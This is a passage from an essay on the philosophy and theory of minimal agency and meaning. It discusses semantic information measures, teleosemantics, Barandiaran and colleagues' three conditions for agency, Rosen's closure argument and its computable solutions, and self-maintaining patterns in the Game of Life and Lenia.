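| A, B, and "C or D" | 1.5 bits | 100% | 90% |
| "A or B", C, and D | 1.5 bits | 75% | 70% |
| "A or B", and "C or D" | 1 bit | 75% | 70% |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 37.5% | 40% |

With full scrambling, the cell heads for a random place. It finds the food a quarter of the time when the food is at A or B and half the time when it is at C or D, which averages 37.5%. Its chance of survival is then 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the value of the information is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

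The cell can lose the distinction between C and D without lowering its chance of survival, but any further scrambling does lower it. So 1.5 of the cell's 2 bits of information are semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this ratio, here 75%, its semantic efficiency. The second and third rows contain the same amount of information, but only the second keeps all the information that matters for the cell's survival.

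The measure also assigns content to individual states. A state's content is the probability of each environmental condition given that state, after the assessor has scrambled away everything that doesn't matter. The cell's state for C therefore means that the food is equally likely to be at C or D.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a similar agent, which starts in the middle of five possible food locations and eats any food within one step. It has about 2.32 bits of information about where the food is, but only about 1.37 bits are semantic, because the agent doesn't need to distinguish among the three middle locations, which are all within reach.

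Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the measure to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves around a two-dimensional world and turns towards any food it senses. They added noise to the direction the sensor reported, ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels, and measured viability as the forager's average lifetime. Small amounts of noise made almost no difference, but beyond a critical level the average lifetime fell sharply. The forager therefore needed only approximate information about the food's direction to live about as long as it did without noise.

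The evidence so far comes mainly from such models. *The Physics of Life* (2025) proposes a laboratory experiment in a flow reactor and suggests that simple non-living particles that can process information could provide another test.

### Does the measure find a system's own meaning?

Sowinski and colleagues call the forager's viability "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from the system's own dynamics. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously say that, in their measure, the scientist chooses the viability function. Their caution seems right, since the forager dies when it runs out of fuel only because the programmers wrote that rule.

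Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy as the viability function. Entropy measures how widely a system's probability is spread over its possible states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways of arranging a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a system with high entropy is very unlikely to be alive. But low entropy doesn't guarantee life. It also doesn't show whether a system has kept its identity, since, as they point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They defend the idea of a viability function by arguing that it applies to every physical system and that continued existence is a precondition for almost any other goal.

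Paper maps are a problem for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of semantic information. People keep accurate maps and throw away misleading ones, so if someone scrambled the correlations between many street maps and the streets they depict, fewer of the maps would still exist in ten years. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, the maps therefore have semantic information about the streets, even though maps are the standard example of something whose meaning depends on a user.

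Kolchinsky and Wolpert could reply that the users preserve the maps. This is reasonable, but it requires the system to maintain itself, which the calculation doesn't check. They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. The example of the maps suggests that an assessor should establish autonomy before measuring semantic information.

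The measure also handles single mistakes poorly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, as it would for a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it. But a frog that usually catches flies and occasionally snaps at a pellet still benefits from its eyesight overall, so its information has positive value even though the frog seems to have been wrong about the pellet.

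### Meaning from history, or direction without content

Teleosemantics, a theory associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, explains the frog's case more easily. Under this theory, a state's content depends on what natural selection favoured the state for. Frogs snap at small dark spots because such spots were usually flies in their ancestors' surroundings, and eating flies helped those ancestors reproduce. The frog's state therefore refers to a fly even when the spot is a pellet.

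Teleosemantics, like the etiological account, has difficulty with systems that have no history of selection. Kolchinsky and Wolpert raise this problem for synthetic organisms, and Bickhard raises it for a lion that suddenly comes into existence as an exact copy of one in a zoo. The copy would hunt just as well as the original, but according to teleosemantics none of its states would have any content. Bickhard also objects that if content depends on the distant past, an animal has no access to that content and can't use it to detect errors.

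A defender could accept the verdict on the lion, since no such lion will ever exist, and deny that an animal needs access to the content of its states. The frog can learn to avoid pellets because they taste bad, without knowing why its ancestors snapped at spots. This is a good reply to the complaint about access, but it doesn't help someone assess a newly built machine, whose states might be as useful to it as an animal's are to the animal.

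The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that natural selection can explain what a simple organism's responses are directed at. But they deny that these responses have content, which would require representing the world in a way that can be true or false. They think content comes only with shared practices such as language. On their view, a bacterium can be directed at sugar without representing that there is sugar ahead.

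Hutto and Myin disagree with Bickhard about whether a failed interaction involves something false. A key that doesn't turn in a lock has failed, but its failure doesn't involve a false representation of the lock. Bickhard draws much the same distinction against Fodor when he says that a receptor occupied by a poison shows at most a functional error, not an error about the world. His critics can ask why the bacterium in the sweetener is any different. His best answer is probably that the receptor doesn't use its error, whereas a system that anticipates a result and changes course when the result doesn't come is using the failure as evidence. Hutto and Myin could agree that such a system is more sophisticated than a key and still say that it only has better-directed responses.

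This dispute may matter less to an assessor than it seems, because both sides can agree about which systems detect and correct their own failures and disagree only about whether to call the result "content".

### A program that learns from its errors

Suppose a program predicts tomorrow's rainfall from today's air pressure. Each day it compares its last prediction with a rain gauge reading and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. The program seems to pass Bickhard's test for system-detectable error. It can make the comparison without stepping outside itself because it contains both the prediction and the reading. The error also changes what it does next. Bickhard also holds that learning is impossible without detectable error, so it would be awkward for him to say that the program learns but detects nothing.

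Bickhard could object that the weather program only predicts, whereas in his model content comes from indications of what a system can do. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025), by contrast, gives a mathematical account of meaning for an agent that never acts. The agent observes its environment, builds the smallest model that predicts it as well as possible, and uses that model to interpret each new observation. But an engineer could easily meet Bickhard's objection by letting the program open and close a greenhouse roof and learn from whether the plants stay dry.

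Defenders of the organizational account object more generally to where the error signal comes from. The program's designers decided that it should reduce the difference between prediction and reading. If they reversed the sign of the error, the program would learn to make its predictions as bad as possible and would run just as well, whereas a bacterium that learned to swim away from food would starve. For Arnellos and colleagues, a system evaluates its errors by what they contribute to its own autonomy, and the program's errors contribute nothing to that.

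As with the recharging robot, the objection has to rest on what depends on the error signal, not on who set it. Yet a person solving a crossword also detects and corrects errors that don't affect her survival, and her thoughts about the clues surely have content. Defenders of the objection can say that her capacity for meaning comes from a body and brain that have to maintain themselves. They then need to explain how meaning extends from hunger to crosswords, and why a similar extension couldn't start from a machine.

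Teleosemantics could lead to a different verdict on the program. Fred Dretske grounded content in an individual's learning history instead of its evolution. On his account, an internal state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates about the conditions for success. Training seems to do something similar when it strengthens the program's response to falling pressure because falling pressure usually precedes rain. Bickhard replies that only an outside observer can see the correlation between such a state and the world, so the correlation can't explain anything inside the system. But the program's errors are inside it, and they would have been different if pressure and rain had been unrelated.

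An assessor who uses only Bickhard's test should therefore pass the program, at least once it can act. To fail the program, the assessor would have to add Collier's requirement of autonomy and defend it separately. The program can have a detectable error but no stake in correcting it, so an assessor needs to examine error detection and stake separately.

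## Three conditions for being an agent

An agent needs more than a stake in what happens. A patient under anaesthetic has a great deal at stake in an operation, but the surgeon is the one who acts. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is the most explicit attempt to specify what an agent needs and to turn the ideas of the autopoietic tradition into a test.

They begin by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. They hope this description is uncontroversial, and they derive three conditions from it.

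- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw its boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its exchanges with the environment and doesn't merely undergo them.
- Normativity: the system regulates those exchanges by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient for a minimal kind of agency. They argue for sufficiency on the grounds that they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three and isn't an agent. This is mainly evidence about how people use the word "agent". They say that experiments or models might lead them to revise the definition.

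A list of conditions doesn't tell an engineer what kind of system would meet them, so they also describe an organization that would. In their summary definition, an agent is "an autonomous organization capable of adaptively regulating its coupling with the environment". The norms it follows must be those "established by its own viability conditions". The coupling is the way the system and its environment affect each other. The full definition has two parts:

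1. The system is autonomous. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions in its environment.
2. The system modulates the coupling adaptively. It alters the constraints on its exchanges with the environment, and the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

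None of these terms presupposes an agent, which is an advantage over definitions that mention a system's "own agenda".

### Drawing the boundary

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define itself, as a cell does by regenerating its membrane and the network inside it. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A pen, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a workplace only for someone who finds it useful to group them. A clock is held together by mechanical links, but which parts belong to it as a clock depends on people who want to know the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots are usually individuals only in these two ways, in that their parts hold together and people judge the whole by how well it performs.

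Under the full definition, assessors can look for dependence between processes. But the definition inherits a problem from organizational closure, since a candle flame seems to count as an individual. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, accepts that tornadoes and similar patterns maintain their own rudimentary identity, but he denies that they are agents, because a tornado can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. The other two conditions therefore have to exclude such cases.

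### Who changes the coupling

Barandiaran and colleagues reject energy use as a test of whether a system is the source of an interaction. The test distinguishes a cell that pumps ions against their natural flow, which does the work itself, from a cell that drifts in a current. But a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding towards a target still seems to be something the bird does.

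Another approach is statistical. If changes inside a system regularly precede and predict changes in its surroundings, the system looks like the source of those changes. Comparing someone who dives off a cliff into the sea with someone who falls off it shows the weakness of this approach. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, and the physical difference lasts only a split second. Statistical measures would probably miss it without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

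They therefore define asymmetry by a weaker notion than causation, which they call modulation. In slightly simplified notation, their three equations are:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S) during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of the environment. Each changes at a rate that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. The third equation introduces an asymmetry between system and environment. For a limited time T, the system's own state changes some of those conditions, p. The environment typically doesn't do this, though it may change p by accident.

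Before the dive, solid ground holds the diver up. The diver's muscle movements (changes in S) remove that constraint (a change in p), and free fall begins. The same movements well back from the edge would have a different effect, so an action depends on its context as well as on the agent.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, is a cell that takes in sugar by diffusion. The inflow is p(E − S), where E and S are the concentrations outside and inside, and p measures how easily sugar crosses the membrane. If E is 50, S is 10 and p is 0.1, then 4 units enter each minute. If the cell opens more channels and raises p to 0.3, then 12 units enter each minute. The sugar still enters by diffusion, but the cell has changed one of the conditions that determine how fast it enters.

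Another assessor could treat p as one more variable in S, with its own equation, because the channels are part of the cell. The model would then contain two coupled systems and no separate modulation, although the cell had not changed. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are hard to treat this way. But they concede that the choice between a parameter and a variable is often up to the modeller, and they want a more principled account of asymmetry.

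### Norms and failed actions

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and her own body produces her tremor. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that the tremor is an action, because it doesn't respond to any norm of hers. They derive an organism's basic norms from self-maintenance, and allow that the organism can meet them to varying degrees.

The full definition doesn't quite capture this idea, because it counts a change in the coupling as adaptive only if the change helps maintain the system. A bacterium that swims towards an indigestible sweetener seems to be trying and failing to feed, and normativity requires that such failures be possible. Read literally, however, the definition implies that the bacterium isn't acting at all, because the swimming doesn't help it.

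The obvious fix is to require only that changes of this kind usually help. An assessor would then need to know how the system had fared on other occasions and which changes were of the same kind. Tomczyk (2024) raises a related practical problem in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. She isn't sure anyone can distinguish movements that serve self-preservation in principle but miss their target from movements that result from a malfunction, such as tremors.

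The definition may also include too much. A flame draws in oxygen, which alters its exchanges with the environment in a way that helps to maintain it. Di Paolo's earlier notion of adaptivity would exclude the flame because it can't detect threats. He and his colleagues presumably intend this stricter sense, but their definition of "adaptive" leaves it out.

### Five verdicts

The following table gives their verdicts on five cases.

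| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does it generate the norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container confines it from outside | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes, it produces and maintains itself | No, its organization doesn't drive the process | Yes, if osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes, her body drives the movements | No | No |
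| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother drives the interaction | Yes, the kitten has to stay warm | No |
| Bacterium whose movement along a chemical gradient depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes, the movement serves its self-maintenance | Yes |

An assessor couldn't reach these verdicts from behaviour alone. If an actor learned to copy a patient's tremor exactly, an assessor who saw only recordings of the two hands couldn't tell which movement was an action. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an assessor must examine a system's internal workings, because all three conditions concern how the system is organized.

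Their ideal is a test that someone could apply "almost automatically" to a model with unlabelled variables. The test would show where the system ended, which norms it had to satisfy and whether it was acting. They admit that their definition is not yet complete, and two competent assessors could disagree even after examining the system's internal workings.

Feeding can affect how a bacterium swims, but a bacterium can also steer by receptors that work the same way however well it is feeding. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that a subsystem with a fixed norm, independent of the agent's current state, is an external constraint on the agent. If so, a bacterium that steers only by such receptors may not be acting, and a person whose hand jerks back from a hot stove may not be either. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open, but they also say that any living system in conditions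 that require it to regulate its interactions is an agent, which seems to include a bacterium that steers either way.

### The smallest agent

In his 2025 paper, Barandiaran keeps the three conditions but renames interactional asymmetry "causal asymmetry". The new name brings back the notion of causation that he and his colleagues had tried to avoid, although he still describes acting as modulating the coupling. One of his examples of a basic agent is a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, with three reactions:

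A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and the M molecules assemble into a membrane around the network. Each turn of the cycle uses one A and produces two, so the reactions can continue while food comes in. The reactions and the membrane also determine the standards each has to meet. B has to yield M fast enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough to keep the cell from bursting, but fast enough to keep the cycle running.

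If the membrane's permeability never changed, the protocell would be an individual with norms, but it would only undergo diffusion, like the cell in passive osmosis. Barandiaran's minimal candidate for an action is the membrane regulating food intake and waste output to keep the protocell going. Swimming towards food is a clearer case of action.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that agents need not be alive, so their choice of material doesn't settle the answer. Barandiaran nonetheless declines to start his account from robots, because they need people for their design and continued existence. Under the 2009 definition, only dependence for continued existence counts against a robot. The 2009 paper allows that agents may need other agents to come into existence, as children do, so a robot that people designed but that then maintained itself would not fail for having had designers.

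The definition also gives builders some guidance. Barandiaran and colleagues warn that connecting sensors to motors is not enough for agency, and that a system that only optimises a function someone else has fixed is not a model of agency. A builder would have to make the system's behaviour affect whether its own organisation persists.

### Tools, groups and swarms

The verdict on the kitten depends on treating the kitten as the system. Tomczyk reports Fred Cummins's objection that an observer could treat the whole cat family as the system instead. The movement would then come from inside the system, and the family would seem to meet all three conditions. Tomczyk thinks the original verdict can be kept, but that observers with different aims may pick out different systems.

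The full definition allows a stronger reply. It requires every process in the network to depend on another and to tend to run down without the network. The mother's life doesn't depend on the kitten, so the family is not an individual. This reply works if the assessor considers whole animals, but less well if they consider narrower processes. Suckling maintains the mother's supply of milk, and the milk keeps the kitten suckling, so an assessor who looked only at nursing would find two processes that sustain each other.

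Tomczyk applies the conditions to a person who uses a device such as a smartphone to solve a problem. Following the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, she treats the person and the device as one extended system if each continuously affects the other. She concludes that this system can be an autonomous agent even though only part of it is alive. But she grants that the system meets the conditions because of the person. This makes the conclusion doubtful, because the person's vital processes don't run down without the phone. It seems simpler to say that the person is the agent and uses the phone.

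She also argues that some groups are agents. One difficulty, raised by John Mingers, is that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, not people, as the components of a social system. Mingers replied that Luhmann hadn't explained how interactions between people give rise to those communications.

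The objection about members has less force against the 2009 definition, which requires processes to sustain one another but doesn't require the group to produce its members. For example, a club's meetings might provide news for its newsletter, while the newsletter brings people to the meetings. If each would stop without the other, the club's processes depend on one another in at least a simple form of the way the definition requires. The club would still have to regulate its dealings with the outside world in a way that helps keep it going.

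In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) apply the three conditions to groups of animals. Simulated birds will flock if they follow three rules: avoid collisions, match their neighbours' velocity and stay near the centre of the flock. Stapleton and Froese think that such a flock may be an individual and probably moves itself, but they don't see how it could have norms. They argue that the flock exists when the birds follow the rules and doesn't when they don't, so it can never be in trouble and adjust to save itself. This argument is a little hasty, because birds could follow a rule more or less strongly, for instance by bunching together when a hawk appears.

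An ant colony is a better candidate for agency. Its members are so specialised that they can't survive alone, and chemical markers distinguish them from outsiders. Individual ants respond to the colony's food supply and temperature in ways that keep both within viable limits, and they sacrifice themselves when intruders attack. But the colony can move to a new site only if each ant walks there. Stapleton and Froese place it between a flock and a multicellular animal, whose parts form a single body. The animal's cells may be too tightly controlled to count as agents themselves, since the body can even make a cell destroy itself.

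They conclude that agency varies by degree along all three dimensions and may be more visible on some timescales than others. A lizard that plays dead lets a cat control their interaction for a while, but it remains an agent. Plants hardly seem to act until someone speeds up a film of them climbing and strangling neighbouring plants. This view allows for intermediate cases, but assessors would have to agree on a timescale before comparing their verdicts.

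### Norms from practices and habits

Many human norms have little to do with staying alive. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) discusses Erik Rietveld's example of a tailor cutting cloth. Whether she cuts it well depends on the garment, the fabric, her tools, the practices of her trade and likely changes in fashion. McGann concludes that norms extend beyond the agent into the situation in which it acts.

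Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms originate in society. They say that the individual internalises these norms and that success or failure then affects her. For example, a tailor who misjudges fashion may lose customers. This explains why the norm matters to her, but an assessor who looked only inside the tailor couldn't tell whether she had cut the cloth well.

The diver poses a different problem because diving for pleasure does not help a person stay alive. The dive fits the definition only if some norms come from something other than metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that such norms can come from habits. In sensorimotor autonomy, the processes that sustain one another are loops of sensing and moving instead of chemical reactions.

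Someone who types with two fingers gets better at it, so she keeps typing that way, and the habit lasts because she keeps enacting it. If she stopped, it would gradually fade. When an unfamiliar keyboard disturbs the habit, she shifts her hands until the old movements work again. The habit therefore has conditions for its own persistence, which provide a standard that doesn't depend on her survival. A single habit may be too simple to count as an autonomous network, but habits can support one another. The diver's swimming lets him dive, for example, and his diving keeps him swimming.

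A computer model makes this idea more precise by simulating a simple robot whose sensors and motors are coupled to an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium". The medium records how the robot's sensor and motor states change as it moves. When a similar state recurs, the medium pushes the robot to behave as it did before. Repetition strengthens a record and disuse weakens it, so some patterns of behaviour last only because the robot keeps repeating them.

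The candidates for individuality in this model are the patterns, not the robot. They are fairly good candidates because they depend on their own activity to continue existing and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. It is less clear whether they regulate the robot's behaviour according to their own norms.

The robot's behaviour might change for either of two reasons, which parallel the two ways bacteria can steer. A pattern might change the behaviour because the pattern is weakening, just as a bacterium might change course because its metabolism is slowing. Or the medium's fixed rules might happen to produce a helpful change regardless of how the pattern is doing, as receptors can guide a bacterium regardless of how well it is feeding. An assessor could investigate by weakening a pattern directly, leaving the robot's surroundings alone, and checking whether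 the robot then behaves in a way that restores it.

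## Can a computation be autonomous?

The habits in that model exist only as numbers that a computer updates. Some researchers think this alone prevents them from being agents, but they may have any of three claims in mind:

- A computer can't simulate the organization of a living thing.
- A computer can simulate it, but the simulation doesn't really have that organization, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.
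- A program can't have goals of its own.

People often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own argument. Someone could think that computers simulate cells well and still deny that any program wants anything.

### Rosen's closed loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made the best-known case that living organization can't be computed. In *Life Itself* (1991), he started from the observation that a physicist can explain a planet's position by its earlier position and the law of gravity, but usually can't explain why the law holds. An organism, however, makes the machinery that turns food into living matter, so a biologist can explain the machinery too.

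Rosen described this with what he called metabolism-repair systems. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set them out in three equations:

B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

A is the food, f is the machinery that converts it, such as enzymes, and B is the resulting network of chemical products. Enzymes wear out, so a repair function, Φ, uses B to make more of them. But something also has to make Φ, and something else has to make that, which could continue forever. Rosen stopped the regress by having B make Φ. B is therefore a product in the first equation, a raw material in the second, and a function in the third.

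A system like this is closed to efficient causation, because it makes everything that does any making inside it. The food can still come from outside. Rosen thought this closure defined life, and he claimed to prove that no Turing machine could compute a model of it. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can.)

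As Mossio and colleagues reconstruct the proof, Rosen assumed that a computable model represents each occurrence of an element by a physically separate state. B as a product and B as a function would then be different things, so something would have to produce the function, and the regress would return. A program that followed the regress would never stop, and Rosen counted a process as simulable only if a Turing machine could compute it in a finite number of steps.

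### Three programs that write one another

Mossio and colleagues answered Rosen by solving his equations in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s. It can express everything a Turing machine can compute, and it lets any function take any other function as its input, including itself. If fA means f applied to A, Rosen's equations become:

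fA = B, ΦB = f, Bf = Φ

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

This equation has f on both sides, so Mossio and colleagues define G as the operation that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). The equation then becomes f = Gf, which means that f is a fixed point of G. G leaves f unchanged, as squaring leaves 1 unchanged. The lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that produces a fixed point for any function, so f = YG solves the equation. B and Φ follow from f, and the result is a program f that produces a program B, which produces a program Φ, which produces f.

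This solution runs in a cycle and never halts. Mossio and colleagues concede that Rosen's proof might be formally correct if "computable" applied only to programs that always halt. But they think that definition is too narrow, because the theory of computation must include programs that run forever. An operating system, for example, is supposed to keep running until someone shuts it down.

In any case, Rosen's equations also have a much simpler solution, in which all three programs halt:

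- B takes any program and writes a new one that always outputs the program it was given.
- f outputs B, whatever its input.
- Φ outputs f, whatever its input.

f takes the food A and outputs B. Φ takes B and outputs f. B takes f and outputs Φ, a program that always outputs f. These programs satisfy all three equations, but they are nothing like metabolism, since f outputs B whatever its food is and Φ just contains a copy of f. Mossio and colleagues likewise call their own solution an existence proof and don't claim that it is biologically interesting. They leave it to theoretical biologists to write three programs that plausibly correspond to metabolism, repair and replication.

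### What the lambda version may have left out

In their 2010 reply, *Closure to efficient causation, computability and artificial life*, María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues argue that there has been confusion about the logic Rosen used to achieve closure. According to *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* (Gatherer and Galpin, 2013), Cárdenas and colleagues objected in that reply that the lambda version omits a crucial component.

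The missing component is probably a condition on Φ. *Ouroboros avatars*, a later paper by Soto-Andrade, Jaramillo and colleagues that shares three authors with the reply, describes this condition. Rosen required that only one Φ could turn B into f. B and f would then determine Φ, so the system would need no further machinery to select it. The three simple programs above don't meet this condition, because many other programs would also output f when given B.

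This is a fair objection to the lambda version, but the condition doesn't make the system uncomputable. Soto-Andrade and colleagues use arithmetic that wraps around at 3, so that 2 + 2 = 1, and allow only functions that multiply by 0, 1 or 2. We can write each function as its multiplier. If A = 1, f = 2, B = 2 and Φ = 1, all of Rosen's equations hold:

- f(A) = 2 × 1 = 2 = B
- Φ(B) = 1 × 2 = 2 = f
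- B(f) = 2 × 2 = 4, which wraps around to 1 = Φ

Here Φ is unique, because neither 0 × 2 nor 2 × 2 gives 2. The system therefore meets Rosen's condition, and anyone can compute it by hand. It is even less like a cell than the three programs, but Rosen's claim covered every system closed to efficient causation.

Other critics attack the steps that led to Rosen's conclusion. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, argue that his proof depends on two unjustified assumptions about machines. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) finds that the existence of the replication function doesn't follow from the rest of the system, and proposes treating it as a postulate about life. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument leaves out time and material. Enactivists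 can't accept this, he says, because they think both matter to living systems.

Some of Rosen's defenders base the claim on impredicativity instead. A definition is impredicative if it defines something in terms of a collection that includes that thing. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are circular but not impredicative. They add that impredicative systems can be computable, such as system F, a formal theory that has influenced the design of programming languages.

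### Simulating a closed chemistry

Two of the authors of the 2010 reply also helped to simulate a system that is closed to efficient causation. Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, modelled three external chemicals, S, T and U, that combine in three reactions:

| Reaction | Catalyst | Role |
|---|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU | Metabolism |
| ST + U → STU | SU | Replacement of the first catalyst |
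| S + U → SU | STU | Replacement of the second catalyst |

The reactions produce both catalysts, and all three products decay. At a low rate of decay, a starting concentration of 0.135 units of STU was enough for the system to build itself up and settle into a steady state. At a higher rate, it needed 11.46 units. With less than that, or with still faster decay, every reaction eventually stopped.

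Piedrafita and colleagues let the system reach its steady state, then suddenly removed every form of STU. The remaining SU could still help make more STU, and the system returned to its steady state. This is good evidence that ordinary software can reproduce how a closed network maintains and repairs itself.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still describes the irreducibility of organizational closure as a proven mathematical result. It argues that closure is all-or-nothing, so adding mechanical parts makes a system more complicated but never closes it. This doesn't follow, because adding one more ordinary part can produce an all-or-nothing property. For example, dominoes form a closed ring only once the last one is placed, even though it is identical to the others.

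Gatherer and Galpin simulated Rosen's system too, but they don't claim to have refuted him. His followers accept that computers can simulate living systems, but deny that such a simulation is a model in Rosen's sense, which must have the same pattern of internal causes as the original. If so, the first claim is false in its ordinary meaning, and the question is what a simulation shares with the thing it simulates.

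### When a simulation is the real thing

Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen on this point. In a Turing machine, the only efficient cause is the head, and no computer makes its own head by running a program. A simulation represents a cell's enzymes as data that the head changes. When the catalysts in Piedrafita and colleagues' simulation run out, for example, the simulated reactions stop, but the processor can go on calculating zeros because it doesn't depend on the simulated products.

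*Genealogies of organizational closure* reports that Rosen made a similar criticism of John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton. He argued that it rests on a confusion between a universal computer and a universal constructor, since being able to calculate anything doesn't make a machine able to build things.

One could reply that the processor plays the part of the laws of nature. Real enzymes don't make the laws of chemistry, so perhaps simulated ones don't have to make the processor. But a processor is also a physical object that a manufacturer built and that could break. The reply works if we ask only about the simulated world, but not if we ask what keeps the whole physical system going.

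Some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A game of chess between two programs is a real game of chess, because chess is defined by the relations between moves. Maturana and Varela also defined autopoiesis by relations and not by material, which suggests that a program could be autopoietic. But they meant relations of production, and it isn't obvious that changing a number in memory produces anything.

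### The glider

Cellular automata make this easier to examine, because their patterns don't have to represent anything else. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is a cell that is either live or dead, and all the cells update together in steps. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

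A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In one of its forms, the top row of a three-by-three square has a live cell in the middle, the second row has one on the right, and all three cells in the bottom row are live. The rule then has the following effects:

| Cell | Live neighbours | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Top middle (live) | 1 | Dies |
| Middle right (live) | 3 | Stays alive |
| Bottom left (live) | 1 | Dies |
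| Bottom middle (live) | 3 | Stays alive |
| Bottom right (live) | 2 | Stays alive |
| Middle left (dead) | 3 | Comes alive |
| Centre (dead) | 5 | Stays dead |
| Just below bottom middle (dead) | 3 | Comes alive |

At each step, two cells die and two others come alive. After four steps, the glider has its original shape again but has moved one square diagonally. No cell stays alive for more than four steps, so the glider persists while its live cells are continually replaced, much as a biological cell replaces its molecules.

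Randall Beer argued in *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015) that some patterns in the game are networks of interdependent processes that construct themselves and maintain their own boundaries. The components are cells of the grid, including the dead cells around the live ones, and the processes are the changes the game's rule produces.

The table shows how live cells depend on earlier ones. The middle-left cell comes alive only because the top-middle, bottom-left and bottom-middle cells are live, and earlier live cells had produced those. If we delete the top-middle cell, the other four don't repair the glider. Within three steps they settle into a motionless ring of six cells.

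If the surroundings are empty, the glider's five live cells also determine where its boundary will be at the next step. They touch 17 dead cells, two of which come alive. The rest stay dead because they have too few or too many live neighbours.

This analysis is exact, which is almost never possible for a biological cell, but it depends on treating the game's rule as physics. Under this rule, an isolated live cell dies immediately, so every pattern is precarious. The rule also makes even a two-by-two block of live cells look self-maintaining, because each cell stays alive thanks to the other three, although nothing in the block ever changes. A critic could say that the block merely persists, like a stone. A defender could answer that a stone's parts don't need to keep one another in existence from moment to moment. Examining the grid can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether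 staying alive for another step counts as being produced.

The glider also needs no energy or raw material, and an outside machine applies the rule. Someone who accepts these differences can reasonably call the glider autopoietic in the space of the grid. Even then, Maturana and Varela wouldn't consider it alive, because they equated life with autopoiesis in physical space.

### Patterns that get round obstacles

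Beer had also worked out which changes in a glider's surroundings destroy it and which it survives. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* that the few studies of this kind suggest glider-like patterns are usually fragile. Hamon and colleagues wanted to know whether a cellular automaton could contain tougher patterns that respond to obstacles.

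The researchers used Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. Their world has two channels. One contains obstacles, whose behaviour they fixed by hand. In the other, patterns can form and move according to rules that the search can change. The researchers don't give the patterns a body, sensors or a brain, and every part of a pattern follows the same local rules.

Most rules produce nothing of interest, and small changes in them can have drastic effects. Hamon and colleagues therefore automated the search, which repeats four steps:

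1. The program chooses a target for the pattern and generates obstacles.
2. It runs the world from a starting pattern and compares the result with the target.
3. It uses gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the error, to adjust both the rules and the starting pattern.
4. It chooses new targets that are varied and increasingly difficult, so that earlier successes help with later ones.

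The search found patterns that hold together and keep moving forward through a field of obstacles. Hamon and colleagues then tested them in conditions the search hadn't included. The patterns were robust to several kinds of damage, to collisions with other patterns and to changes in their size. When several shared a world, they kept their individuality, and some attracted one another or reproduced, although the search had trained each one alone.

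Hamon and colleagues call this sensorimotor agency, which they define as a system's ability to form its own body, maintain itself as an individual, and behave functionally in its environment. A pattern that disintegrates against an obstacle loses something that one going round it keeps, so these patterns are much better candidates for agency than the original glider.

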